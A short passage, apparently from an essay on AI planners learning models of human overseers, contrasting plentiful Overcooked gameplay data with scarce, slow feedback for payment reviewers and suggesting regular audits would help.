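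Data will be much scarcer outside games. Carroll and colleagues had about 18,000 time steps of human play for each kitchen. A payment reviewer who handles 20 batches a day would need 900 working days to give that many verdicts, and she would change in the meantime. Most planners will be unable to learn a detailed model of one overseer by imitation, so they will depend more on assumptions or on data from other people.

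Reviewers also get slower feedback than Overcooked players, who see within seconds that they are blocking each other and can step aside. A reviewer who approves a faulty payment may not find out for months, if ever. The participants in the coding study improved after they saw their results, which suggests that regular audits could make reviewers more accurate as well as giving planners better data about them.
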